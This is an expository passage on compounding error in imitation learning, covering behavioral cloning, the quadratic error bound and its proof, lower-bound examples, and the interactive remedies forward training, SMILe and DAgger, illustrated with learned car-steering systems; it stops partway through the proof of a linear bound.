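# Compounding errors in learned policies that shape their own inputs

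## Imitation learning and the states a policy brings about

Imitation learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task from recordings of a person or another system doing it. For example, a person drives a car while cameras film the road and a sensor logs the steering, and a program then learns to produce the person's steering from the camera images. Engineers use imitation learning for cars, drones and robot arms. Chatbot training includes a stage of the same form, in which a language model learns to reproduce example answers. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that showing a robot what to do can be easier than programming the behavior or writing a formula that scores it, and avoids trial and error that may be costly or unsafe.

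Imitation learning has a long-known weakness called compounding error. A policy's actions affect its later inputs, so one small mistake can lead to a situation that appears nowhere in the recorded demonstrations, where further mistakes are more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this error can grow with the square of the task's length.

### States, actions and costs

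The theory divides time into steps. At each step the world is in some *state*. For a car, the state is roughly its position in the lane, its direction and speed, and whatever is on the road ahead. The learner chooses an *action*, such as turning the wheel, and the world moves to a new state by rules (the *dynamics*) that the learner usually does not know. A car with a camera has only an image, which may leave out part of the state, but for now we can treat the image as the state.

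A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *expert*, written $\pi^*$, is the policy being copied. Despite the name, the expert need not be optimal. It can be an ordinary human driver, an older control program or a set of historical logs. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of steps in one run of the task. A ten-minute drive with ten steering decisions a second has a horizon of 6,000.

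Taking action $a$ in state $s$ has a cost $C(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, so the total cost of a $T$-step run is at most $T$. We write $C_\pi(s)$ for the average cost in state $s$ when $\pi$ chooses the action.

The remaining ingredient is the *state distribution*. Imagine ten thousand runs with $\pi$ in control, and throw every state from every run onto one heap. The share of the heap that each state takes up is $d_\pi$. (The shares at step $t$ alone are $d_\pi^t$, and $d_\pi$ is their average over the $T$ steps.) Do the same with the expert in control and the heap gives $d_{\pi^*}$. In the notation of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the total cost of a policy is

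$$J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\big[C_\pi(s)\big]=T\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[C_\pi(s)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}$ means the average over states drawn from $d$. In words: the number of steps times the average cost per step. The policy appears twice on the right-hand side. It picks the action in each state, and through $d_\pi$ it also has a hand in which states come up at all. Nearly everything difficult about the subject comes from that second appearance.

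A learner rarely observes $C$. Recordings show the driver's actions but not the cost of a meter of drift. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, note that a mismatch cost can replace the true one. This cost is 1 whenever the learner's action differs from the expert's in the same state, and 0 otherwise. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, $J(\pi^*)$ is then zero and $J(\pi)$ is the expected number of disagreements in a run.

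### What supervised learning assumes

Supervised learning is the standard way to learn from examples labeled with the right answer. To build a program that reads handwritten digits, engineers collect labeled images, fit the program to most of them, and test it on the rest. If it misreads 2% of the test images, they expect it to misread about 2% of digits when the post office uses it.

That expectation assumes that the examples are *independent*, so that one image carries no information about the next, and *identically distributed*, so that the images at the post office come from the same mix as those in the collection. In his doctoral thesis, *Interactive Learning for Sequential Decisions and Predictions*, Ross (2013) described this assumption as the basis of much of the theory of supervised learning. He also saw its failure as a main reason why machine learning had done so much less for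 control than for translation or spam filtering.

*Behavioral cloning* applies supervised learning to the expert's recordings as if the assumption held. The recipe is short: collect pairs of states and expert actions, choose a class of policies $\Pi$ (say, all settings of a certain neural network), choose a loss $\ell(s,\pi)$ that measures how far the policy's action in $s$ is from the expert's, and search for the policy with the lowest average loss. There is no further contact with the expert or the world. Set beside what the user of the policy would want, it looks like this:

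$$\text{cloning: } \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]\qquad\qquad \text{wanted: } \min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

The average on the left is taken over the expert's states, and the average on the right over the learner's own. Cloning measures only the first, but the learner's performance depends on the second. When the loss is the probability of disagreeing with the expert, the first average is the *training error*, written $\varepsilon$. Testing on held-out recordings does not measure the second average, because those recordings also come from $d_{\pi^*}$. For this reason, *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a driving simulator, treats a low loss on held-out data as necessary but insufficient evidence that a policy can drive.

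It would be natural to minimize the right-hand expression directly. The trouble is that nobody can write down $d_\pi$ without knowing the dynamics; as Ross and colleagues explain, one can only sample from it, by letting $\pi$ act. Each change to the policy then changes the data that score it. A loss with a single valley on a fixed set of states can acquire several once the states move with the policy, and a search that goes steadily downhill may end in the wrong one. (Their own way round this was to train on the learner's own states, with the expert supplying the right action for each.)

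Driving also violates the independence assumption, though this does less harm. Two frames filmed a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a steering network that a team at NVIDIA trained on only ten frames per second of video, because a higher rate would have added near-duplicates with little new information. Such repetition mostly wastes data, whereas a change in the distribution means that the test score measures performance on inputs unlike those the policy will meet.

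*Imitation Learning with Behavior Cloning*, a set of lecture slides by Fragkiadaki and Salakhutdinov (2021), compares labeling video with driving. Suppose a program watches video from a shop and labels each frame with the product, if any, that a customer bought. A wrong label at frame 50 doesn't change frame 51, so errors add up but don't cause further errors. Driving also involves a sequence of frames, but when the program steers the car, frame 51 depends on its output at frame 50.

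### A car that has only seen good driving

A learned policy might steer a car along a straight road at 72 km/h, making a decision every half second, or every 10 meters. In every frame of its training data, the car is in the middle of the lane and points along it, and the driver holds the wheel straight. The policy does the same except when a certain kind of shadow falls across the road, which makes it steer briefly to the right and turn the car by one degree. Such shadows appear in one training frame in a thousand, so the training error is 0.001.

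The table shows the car at the twitch and at each of the three steps after it, with a loss of 1 for each disagreement with the driver.

| Step | State at the start of the step | What the driver would do there | What the policy does | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Centered, pointing along the lane, shadow ahead | Hold the wheel straight | Twitches right | 1 |
| 2 | Centered, pointing 1° to the right | Steer gently left | Holds the wheel straight | 1 |
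| 3 | 17 cm right of center, pointing 1° to the right | Steer gently left | Holds the wheel straight | 1 |
| 4 | 35 cm right of center, pointing 1° to the right | Steer gently left | Holds the wheel straight | 1 |

At the end of step 4 the car is 52 cm off center. A car 1.8 meters wide in a 3.5-meter lane has 85 cm to spare on each side, so its wheels cross the line two steps later, well after the shadow is gone. The policy made four errors on this stretch, but testing it on the driver's own four frames from the same stretch would have found only one.

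The policy holds the wheel straight at step 2 because the recordings contain no examples of steering back toward the middle. The rules "follow the bend of the road" and "follow the bend of the road and also steer back toward the middle" give identical answers on every frame the driver produced, so training may settle on either. More hours of the same flawless driving would not distinguish them. We can't predict what a real network would do with a tilted view; the example assumes it treats the view like the most similar one in its training data.

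Human drivers wander a little, so recordings of their driving contain some corrections, but Bojarski and colleagues judged them too few. They wrote that training on human driving alone "is not sufficient" because the car would slowly drift off the road. They mounted extra cameras to the left and right of the central one, so that each moment of ordinary driving also yielded views from a car out of position, and they warped the images to produce further shifts and rotations. They labeled each altered image with steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. The artificial displacements were spread twice as widely as those measured in human drivers. The trained car steered itself for about 98% of a typical drive in New Jersey. The paper gives no matching figure for a network trained without the altered images, so the result supports the diagnosis but doesn't show how much difference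 those images made.

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a later account from the same project, describes an example closer to the table above. A small robot vehicle followed a path for a few tens of meters and then drifted off it. The team suspected that the network had learned from its training images to recover from a sideways shift but not from pointing the wrong way, and added rotated images to test this. Training a policy to recover from one kind of mistake may not prepare it for another.

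These failures persist in larger networks. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that behavioral cloning of human driving logs remains the dominant way to train systems that turn camera images directly into a driving plan. They started a cloned driver near the edge of the road, a position that is rare in expert logs, and it failed to steer back and left the road. A policy with the same architecture that had trained on states from its own simulated driving slowed down and returned to the lane. This is a single case chosen to illustrate the point, but it shows the failure in the table. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a similar example for robot arms, in which a slightly misaligned grasp leads to views that no demonstration contains.

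### Shifts from outside and shifts of the policy's own making

In machine learning, *distribution shift* means any difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Most familiar cases are *external*, meaning that the shift would have happened whatever the policy did. For example, a car learns from recordings made in July and then drives in January, when snow hides the lane markings and the tires grip less. The car in the table faces a *self-induced* shift. It is on the same road on the same afternoon, but its own steering produces unfamiliar views.

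Having the expert drive again under the conditions of use separates shift caused by those conditions from shift caused by the policy's own errors. In January, the expert's states still differ from those recorded in July, so the winter shift remains. On the July road, the expert stays in the middle of the lane, and the shift caused by the policy disappears.

The remedies differ accordingly. A few weeks of recordings from a careful driver in the snow would go a long way toward fixing the winter problem, and would do little for a car that cannot recover from a one-degree error. NVIDIA's data make a fair test of this. The roughly 72 hours of driving already covered clear, cloudy, foggy, snowy and rainy weather, by day and by night, and the team still had to manufacture the off-center views. (The two kinds of shift also feed each other, of course. Ice makes the first mistake likelier, and the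 drift takes over from there.)

Self-induced shift also poses what Spencer and colleagues call a chicken-or-egg problem, because the test distribution depends on the policy's earlier decisions. Standard corrections for distribution shift start from a sample of the inputs the system will meet and adjust the training to match. Such a sample can be collected for January roads before training, but not for the states that the policy itself will bring about.

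Recent work treats these cases separately. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) addresses external shift, allowing the dynamics to change arbitrarily between training and test, and lets the policy abstain in situations it cannot handle. Seo and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, address training sets that do not represent $d_{\pi^*}$ because collection was biased or parts of the demonstrations are missing. Any shift the policy causes adds to this mismatch.

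### How far apart two distributions are

Statements about how far a policy strays need a number for the gap between $d_\pi$ and $d_{\pi^*}$. The usual choice is *total variation distance*. Take any event, such as "the car is more than 30 cm off center", and compare the probabilities that the two distributions give it. The total variation distance is the largest difference that any event can produce:

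$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_{A}\,\big|P(A)-Q(A)\big|.$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they share no states. In the four steps of the table, the event whose frequency differs most between the two drivers is "centered and pointing along the lane". The expert is in that condition all the time and the learner a quarter of the time, so the distance is 3/4.

Total variation suits costs between 0 and 1, because the average of any such cost under $P$ differs from its average under $Q$ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. In the table, the difference equals this bound of 3/4, since the policy's average cost is 1/4 on the expert's four states and 1 on its own four. So if the two distributions are close in total variation, a low error on the expert's states guarantees a low error on the learner's.

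The measure depends only on whether states coincide, not on how near they are to each other. A car that is always one centimeter off center is at distance 1 from a car that is always centered, and so is a car that is always in a ditch. The measure is also hard to estimate when the states are camera images or long histories, so experimenters often use a cruder one. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026), which studies a robot that plays air hockey, compared each stretch of play with the most similar stretch in the training set. At the 95th percentile, the gap was 16.8 times larger when the student policy was in control than when its teacher was. That ratio shows that the student had moved far from its training data, but it does not measure how many goals the student lost as a result.

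## 1989 to 2010: errors that grow with the square of the horizon

The first well-known learned driver already had the problem of missing recoveries. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a neural network that steered the Navlab, a Chevy van that Carnegie Mellon University had fitted with a video camera, a laser range finder and onboard computers. The network, tiny by present standards, took in 1,217 numbers, most of them from a 30-by-32-pixel camera image, passed them through 29 hidden units and chose among 45 steering directions. In sunny fall weather, it drove the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus.

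Pomerleau trained this first network on 1,200 artificial road images rather than on a human's driving, because filming enough real roads under enough different conditions looked impractical. The program that drew the images varied nearly 200 settings, including the van's position relative to the middle of the road. The correct answer for each image was the curve that would bring the van to the middle 7 meters further on, so the training set included many examples of how to recover from being out of position.

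Pomerleau wanted to replace the drawings with a person at the wheel, and he saw in advance what would go wrong: a network that had watched only accurate driving would not know how to get back to the middle after a mistake. He made the change around 1990. (Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, calls ALVINN the seminal work of the field and describes it as learning from recorded human steering, which fits this later version.)

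### Making the missing examples

Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a new method, training "on-the-fly", that took about five minutes. A person drove the van at roughly 4 miles per hour while a smaller network, with five hidden units, learned to predict the person's steering direction from the current camera image. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the training data included no images from positions where the van needed to recover.

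To fill the gap, software turned each image into 14 more, in which the van appeared shifted by up to 1.25 meters to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees off course. Pomerleau knew the camera's height and angle, so he could use perspective geometry to calculate how the ground would look from each new position. To choose a new steering direction for each altered image, he assumed that the driver had been heading for a point a fixed distance ahead, and labeled the image with the steering that would take the displaced van to the same point.

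Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, another account of the project, describes only sideways shifts, seven to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimeters. The rotations matter because a van can be in the middle of the road and still point off the road. Decades later, NVIDIA's team added rotated images to its robot vehicle's training data for the same reason.

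Long straight stretches posed a separate problem because a run of similar images could make the network forget how to take bends. Pomerleau therefore kept a store of 200 training images and replaced only 15 at a time. The trained network drove the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on parts of the road where it had not trained. Pomerleau reported no run without the altered images, so these papers don't show how badly the van would have driven without them.

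The trick requires knowing what the camera would see from a position it never occupied and what the driver would do there, neither of which is in the recordings. Both can be calculated with simple geometry on a road, but not easily for a robot hand that has half dropped a cup. Even on a road, the altered images covered only the displacements that Pomerleau had thought of. One network learned to drive a dirt road with a ditch on its right. When he sent the van back the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side.

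### The bound and its proof

Pomerleau gave the diagnosis in words, and Ross and Bagnell turned it into a theorem in 2010, in a paper that also introduced two remedies, forward training and SMILe. Bagnell later explained the puzzle behind it with a program that learned to steer in a racing game. The car drove off the road even though a simple linear predictor was adequate for the steering and the program's error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, which ruled out overfitting.

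The theorem, in the form in which Ross and colleagues restated it a year later, starts from the training error $\varepsilon$ on the expert's own states. For every cost function with values between 0 and 1,

$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon .$$

The difficulty is that the theorem measures error on the expert's own states. Spencer and colleagues restate it with the error measured on the learner's states instead. The inequality also holds under that condition, but nobody can check the condition from recordings of the expert.

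For the proof, suppose that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the error at step $t$, meaning the learner's chance of disagreeing with the expert in the states that the expert occupies at that step. Since $\varepsilon$ is the average of these errors over the $T$ steps, $\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_T=T\varepsilon$.

Now imagine the expert and the learner driving in two copies of the same world, with the same start and the same luck, so that a gust of wind that hits one car also hits the other. Until the learner makes a mistake, both have taken the same actions and are in the same state. Its first mistake therefore always happens in a state where the expert is too. The chance that this first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, and so

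$$P(\text{a mistake by step }t)\;\le\;\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots+\varepsilon_t .$$

Before the first mistake the two cars pay the same cost at every step. From the mistake onward, assume the worst: the learner pays the full cost of 1 at each step and the expert pays nothing. The learner's expected extra cost at step $t$ is then no more than the probability above. Adding up over the run gives

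$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i\;\le\;T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon_i\;=\;T^2\varepsilon .$$

In the lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning*, Sokolov (2018) derives the same double sum slightly differently, by splitting the states at each step into those reached with an earlier mistake and those reached without one.

The bound has two factors of $T$ because a mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps. The expression in the middle of the last line is more exact, because it counts only the $T-i+1$ steps that remain when a mistake happens at step $i$. Earlier mistakes can therefore do more damage. If the error is the same at every step, the sum is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, about half of $T^2\varepsilon$. The full $T^2\varepsilon$ allows for the case where all of the error occurs at step 1.

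### One kilometer with the shadow-shy car

The car whose steering twitched at shadows had a training error of 0.001 and made a decision every 10 meters, so a one-kilometer trip has $T=100$ decisions. If its mistakes did not affect its later inputs, it would disagree with the driver $100\times0.001=0.1$ times per trip on average, or about once in ten trips. The theorem's upper bound is 10 disagreements per trip, and the finer sum lowers it to 5.05.

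The finer sum is nearly right for this car. On about nine trips in ten, the car meets no shadow and drives perfectly. On the other trips it meets one, typically around halfway, never steers back, and disagrees with the driver at each of the remaining fifty or so steps. Averaged over all trips, that is about five disagreements per trip.

The exact figure is a little lower, because adding up the probabilities counts trips with two shadows twice. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the exact calculation for a learner that gets "completely lost" at its first error. The chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and the loss from there is $T-t+1$. Multiplying the two and summing over all steps gives 4.89 with the car's numbers.

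The table gives the extra cost for other training errors, still with $T=100$. No run can cost more than 100.

| Training error $\varepsilon$ | Mistakes without consequences, $T\varepsilon$ | Lost for good after the first mistake, exact | Finer sum, $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$ | Theorem, $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.505 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.89 | 5.05 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 37.2 | 50.5 | 100 |
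| 0.05 | 5 | 81.1 | 252.5 | 500 |

In the third row the theorem stops being informative. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/T$, the term $T^2\varepsilon$ reaches $T$, and an extra cost of at most $T$ is something that every policy can promise, including one that steers at random. A learner that agrees with the expert on 99% of the expert's states sounds good, but over 100 steps the theorem guarantees nothing about it. (The finer sum lasts about twice as long, until $\varepsilon=2/(T+1)$.)

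Real horizons are often much longer than 100. For the ten-minute drive with 6,000 steering decisions, the guarantee is empty unless the learner disagrees with the driver less than once in 6,000 frames. To guarantee an average extra cost of no more than 0.01 per step, the training error would have to be below about 1.7 in a million. An error that small would be hard to measure, let alone achieve, because engineers would need millions of held-out frames to see a handful of mistakes. Doubling the length of the drive would require a quarter of the training error to guarantee the same total extra cost.

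Many cloned policies with $\varepsilon$ above $1/T$ may work well even though the guarantee is empty for them. The theorem can't be used to distinguish them from the ones that don't.

### A sequence that flips

No proof can replace $T^2\varepsilon$ with something smaller without further assumptions, because in some problems a policy does lose that much. Matti Kääriäinen found one such problem in 2006, four years before the theorem, while studying programs that label sequences.

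Suppose a program must label each of $T$ items in a sequence 0 or 1, and it predicts each label from the item and the preceding label. During training the preceding label is always correct, but in use it is the program's own previous answer. In the version Sokolov works through, the correct label is the same for every item, and the program repeats the preceding label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and switches with probability $\varepsilon$. Its error rate on the training data is therefore $\varepsilon$. In use, one switch makes every later answer wrong until another switch happens to correct it.

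Let $p_t$ be the probability that the answer at step $t$ is wrong. It is wrong if the last answer was wrong and the program repeated it, or if the last answer was right and the program switched:

$$p_t=(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{t-1}+\varepsilon\,(1-p_{t-1}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-2p_t=(1-2\varepsilon)(1-2p_{t-1}).$$

Starting from a correct label, $p_0=0$, this gives $p_t=\tfrac12\big(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\big)$. The sum over all steps is the expected number of wrong labels, and it is the formula that Ross and colleagues quote from Kääriäinen:

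$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12 .$$

For small $\varepsilon T$ this is close to $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, the finer sum from the proof. With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the program gets 4.73 labels wrong on average, compared with 0.1 if it could always read the correct preceding label. A sequence ten times as long has about 284 wrong labels, sixty times as many. The increase is less than a hundredfold because in longer sequences a second switch more often cancels the first. On very long sequences the program is wrong about half the time, which is the worst it can do on average, so errors grow with the square of the length only while $\varepsilon T$ is small.

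Sequence labelers can avoid compounding errors by predicting each label from the whole input and never from other predictions. *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*, a blog post that credits Kääriäinen with the lower bound, points to this alternative. With this approach, an average error of $\varepsilon$ means only $T\varepsilon$ wrong labels, but the learning problem is harder because the program has to find what it needs in the entire sequence. A driver cannot use this approach because the road ahead depends on where the car already is.

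### A fork in the road

Ross and Bagnell's own example reaches the bound exactly with only three states. The run begins in $s_0$. The expert always takes the correct action, which leads to $s_1$, and stays there with zero cost for the rest of the run. The wrong action leads to $s_2$, which the expert never visits.

The learner makes no mistakes in $s_1$. At the fork it takes the wrong branch with probability $\varepsilon T$ (which requires $\varepsilon\le1/T$). If it does, it keeps choosing the wrong action in $s_2$ and incurs a loss of 1 at every step of the run.

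Its training error is easy to work out. The expert spends one step out of $T$ at the fork and the others in $s_1$, so the heap of expert states consists of $s_0$ in a share of $1/T$, $s_1$ in a share of $(T-1)/T$, and no $s_2$ at all:

$$\frac1T\cdot\varepsilon T+\frac{T-1}{T}\cdot0+0\cdot1=\varepsilon .$$

The learner always errs in $s_2$, but that error has weight zero. In use, the learner incurs a cost of $T$ with probability $\varepsilon T$ and zero otherwise, for an expected cost of $T^2\varepsilon$. With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, it goes wrong at the fork one time in ten and then incurs a cost at all 100 steps, so its expected cost is 10. The expert has zero cost, so this exactly equals the theorem's limit. For an expert with nonzero cost, Ross and colleagues give the learner's cost as $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$, which is just under the limit.

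A fork can also cause quadratic error in tasks without a fixed end, where theorists weight later rewards less and less by a discount factor $\gamma$, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the horizon. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives an example with two branches that the system can never leave. The expert takes the better branch 90% of the time and the clone 85% of the time. They differ in only this decision, but its consequences last forever. The paper uses this example to show that a quadratic dependence on $1/(1-\gamma)$ is tight.

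### What "tight" means

The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is tight, meaning that at least one case, the fork, reaches it. Nobody can therefore prove a smaller bound from $\varepsilon$ and $T$ alone. This does not imply that cloned policies usually lose $T^2\varepsilon$, or that doubling the length of a particular task will quadruple the loss.

The proof assumes that the learner never recovers from a mistake, but many learners do. Pomerleau's network and a hypothetical copy trained without the altered images might match the human driver equally well on the human's own frames. Both would then have the same $\varepsilon$ and the same guarantee, although one steers back to the middle and the other may not. Everything the network learns from the altered images concerns states with little or no weight in $d_{\pi^*}$, so it does not improve the guarantee. Bagnell suggests reading $T$ as an effective horizon,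 the length of time for which one mistake can keep causing others. On a task where cars drift back to the middle by themselves, the effective horizon may be a few steps, however long the drive.

The bound also depends on how cost is counted. The second factor of $T$ enters because a learner that has made one mistake can incur cost at every later step. If a robot either completes its task or fails, and failure costs 1 in total, the extra cost is at most the chance of making any mistake, which is at most $T\varepsilon$. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the 2010 proof to tasks of this kind and obtains this bound. The improvement is partly a change of units, though. For $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the limit is a 10% chance of failure when failure costs 1 in total, and 10 points out of a possible 100 when cost is counted at every step. Both limits are $T\varepsilon$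 as a share of the worst possible result.

In the 2010 example, one recording of the expert shows the right action in both $s_0$ and $s_1$, so a program that merely memorized it would copy the expert perfectly and never take the wrong branch. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*. The example therefore limits what anyone can conclude from a given training error, but it does not show that a sensible learning method, given a certain number of recordings, would make that error in that place. Proving that quadratic growth is unavoidable for every method requires a problem in which the recordings lack information the learner needs. The choice of $\varepsilon$ as the measure of training error is also open to question. A 2024 result avoids quadratic growth under some conditions by using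 log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action.

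## 2010 to 2011: training on the learner's own states

In the fork example, the cloned policy always errs in $s_2$, which the expert never visits. One remedy is *interactive imitation*, in which the learner acts and the expert labels the states the learner reaches with the right action. Ross and Bagnell proposed two remedies in 2010, forward training and SMILe. Both start with the expert in control and gradually hand over to the learned policy. DAgger, which Ross and Bagnell developed with Geoffrey Gordon soon afterwards, is the one roboticists still use.

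### One policy for every step

Forward training learns a separate policy for each of the $T$ steps, in order. The first policy, $\pi_1$, needs only ordinary supervised learning, because the first state of a run doesn't depend on the policy. Engineers then start new runs in which $\pi_1$ takes the first action and the expert takes the second. They train $\pi_2$ on the states that $\pi_1$ led to, labeled with the expert's actions. In general, $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_{t-1}$ take the first $t-1$ actions, the expert takes the action at step $t$, and $\pi_t$ learns from it.

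Suppose $\pi_1$ is the policy that twitches at shadows. About one run in a thousand reaches step 2 with the car pointing one degree to the right, and in that run the driver steers gently left. The driver's own recordings lacked this example. It appears in the new data about as often as it will occur when $\pi_2$ is used, because $\pi_1$ produces the states in both cases. With only a hundred runs per step, it would probably not appear at all. Bagnell points out that later policies can learn to recover from the errors of earlier ones by copying the teacher's recoveries.

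Training a separate policy for each step is impractical for long tasks. A ten-minute drive with ten decisions a second would need 6,000 policies. Collecting a single label for each would take 6,000 drives averaging five minutes, or 500 hours, and a policy needs far more than one label. The engineers can't stop training early, because a car with only the first 3,000 policies can drive for only five minutes. Most of the work would also be redundant, because steering at step 3,001 is no different from steering at step 3,000.

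### A mixture that gradually replaces the expert

SMILe, short for stochastic mixing iterative learning, trains policies that can act at any step. It starts with $\pi_0=\pi^*$, so the expert makes every decision. In round $n$, it trains a new policy $\hat\pi_n$ to copy the expert on the states that the previous mixture $\pi_{n-1}$ visits, and then transfers some of the expert's share of the decisions to the new policy:

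$$\pi_n=\pi_{n-1}+\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big(\hat\pi_n-\pi_0\big).$$

At every step, SMILe randomly picks one policy from the sum to act, using the weights as probabilities. The expert's probability after $n$ rounds is $(1-\alpha)^n$, so a larger $\alpha$ makes it shrink faster. With $\alpha=0.1$, it is 90% after one round, 81% after two and 12% after twenty. When training ends, SMILe removes the expert and scales up the other probabilities so that they sum to 1.

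SMILe can stop after any round and doesn't need a fixed horizon, but its guarantee of nearly linear growth requires $\alpha$ of order $1/T^2$ and a number of rounds of order $T^2\log T$. For the one-kilometer trip with 100 decisions, $T^2\ln T$ is about 46,000.

Ross and colleagues also objected to the mixture because some of its policies are worse than others and the controller may be unstable. The first learned policy, $\hat\pi_1$, is an ordinary behavioral clone, since it trains only on the expert's states. With $\alpha=0.1$ and twenty rounds, the clone makes 11% of the decisions, the largest share, while the newest policy makes 1.5%. At ten decisions a second, the clone would steer the car about once a second.

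### DAgger

*DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, keeps the data from every round and trains one new policy on all of it.

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal D$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, carry out several runs with the mixed policy $\pi_i=\beta_i\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step, the expert chooses the action with probability $\beta_i$, and the current learned policy chooses it otherwise.
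3. Ask the expert what it would do in every state that came up, whoever was in control at the time.
4. Add these pairs of states and expert actions to $\mathcal D$.
5. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole of $\mathcal D$ by supervised learning.
6. Repeat from step 2 until $N$ rounds are complete, then return the learned policy that does best in validation.

Usually $\beta_1=1$, which makes the first round plain behavioral cloning. In the simplest version, $\beta_i=0$ in every later round, so the learner acts alone. Alternatively, $\beta_i$ can be lowered gradually, for example by halving it each round. This helps because early policies make many mistakes and can spend whole runs in states that a better policy would never visit, and an occasional expert action gets them out.

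Old data stay in the set to keep the learner from forgetting earlier situations and to steady the training. In *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, notes from a course that Bagnell taught, Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025) explain that each new batch is a smaller fraction of the total, so the policy should eventually stop changing much. By round 20, the new batch is a twentieth of the data.

In step 3, the expert must say what to do even in states that a competent driver would never enter. A planning program can compute an answer for any state, but the task is harder for a person, who has to turn a wheel that doesn't steer the car because DAgger records the correction without carrying it out. *HG-DAgger* (2018), which tested the method with human drivers, found that training became unstable as the learner took over more of the control. It suggested that the car's failure to respond felt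 to the driver like a lag in the steering and made the labels worse. People also struggle to label recordings afterwards, according to *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023), because human motor control depends on timely feedback.

Step 2 requires running unfinished policies. In round 2 of the simplest version, the policy in control is a behavioral clone, which is prone to driving off the road. This is harmless in a video game but could kill someone on a public street. A positive $\beta_i$ reduces the danger somewhat, but the expert takes control at random times, whereas a safety driver would want control when the car is about to crash. Later algorithms ask the expert less often or let a person take over when things go wrong.

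### Handing over one step later each time

Training on the learner's own states leads to a different guarantee. Suppose that a policy $\pi$ disagrees with the expert with average probability $\varepsilon$ per step on the states that $\pi$ itself visits. (In the quadratic theorem, $\varepsilon$ was the same average over the expert's states.) Suppose also that one wrong action can add at most $u$ to the total cost if the expert takes every action after it. We call $u$ the *recovery cost*. Then, for every cost function with values between 0 and 1,

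$$J(\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon .$$

Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ to the end of the run when action $a$ is taken in state $s$ and the expert acts from then on. The number $u$ must satisfy $Q_t(s,a)-Q_t(s,\pi^*(s))\le u$ for every action $a$, every step $t$ and every state $s$ that the learner can reach at that step.

The proof replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. For a run of four steps, this gives the sequences EEEE, LEEE, LLEE, LLLE and LLLL, where E is a step on which the expert acts and L is a step on which the learner acts. The average cost is $J(\pi^*)$ for EEEE and $J(\pi)$ for LLLL, so the difference between expert and learner is the sum of the four differences between neighboring sequences.

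In general, let $J_k$ be the expected cost when the learner acts for the first $k$ steps and the expert acts for the rest. Then $J_0=J(\pi^*)$, $J_T=J(\pi)$ and

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_t-J_{t-1}\big).$$

Two neighboring runs differ only in who acts at step $t$. In both, the learner has acted at every earlier step, so the state at step $t$ comes from $d_\pi^t$, the learner's own distribution. In both, the expert acts at every later step. If the learner and the expert would choose the same action in that state, the two runs have the same expected cost. If not, the difference is at most $u$. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the learner's chance of disagreeing at step $t$ of its own runs. Then

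$$J_t-J_{t-1}=\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\big[Q_t(s,\pi)-Q_t(s,\pi^*)\big]\;\le\;u\,\varepsilon_t .$$

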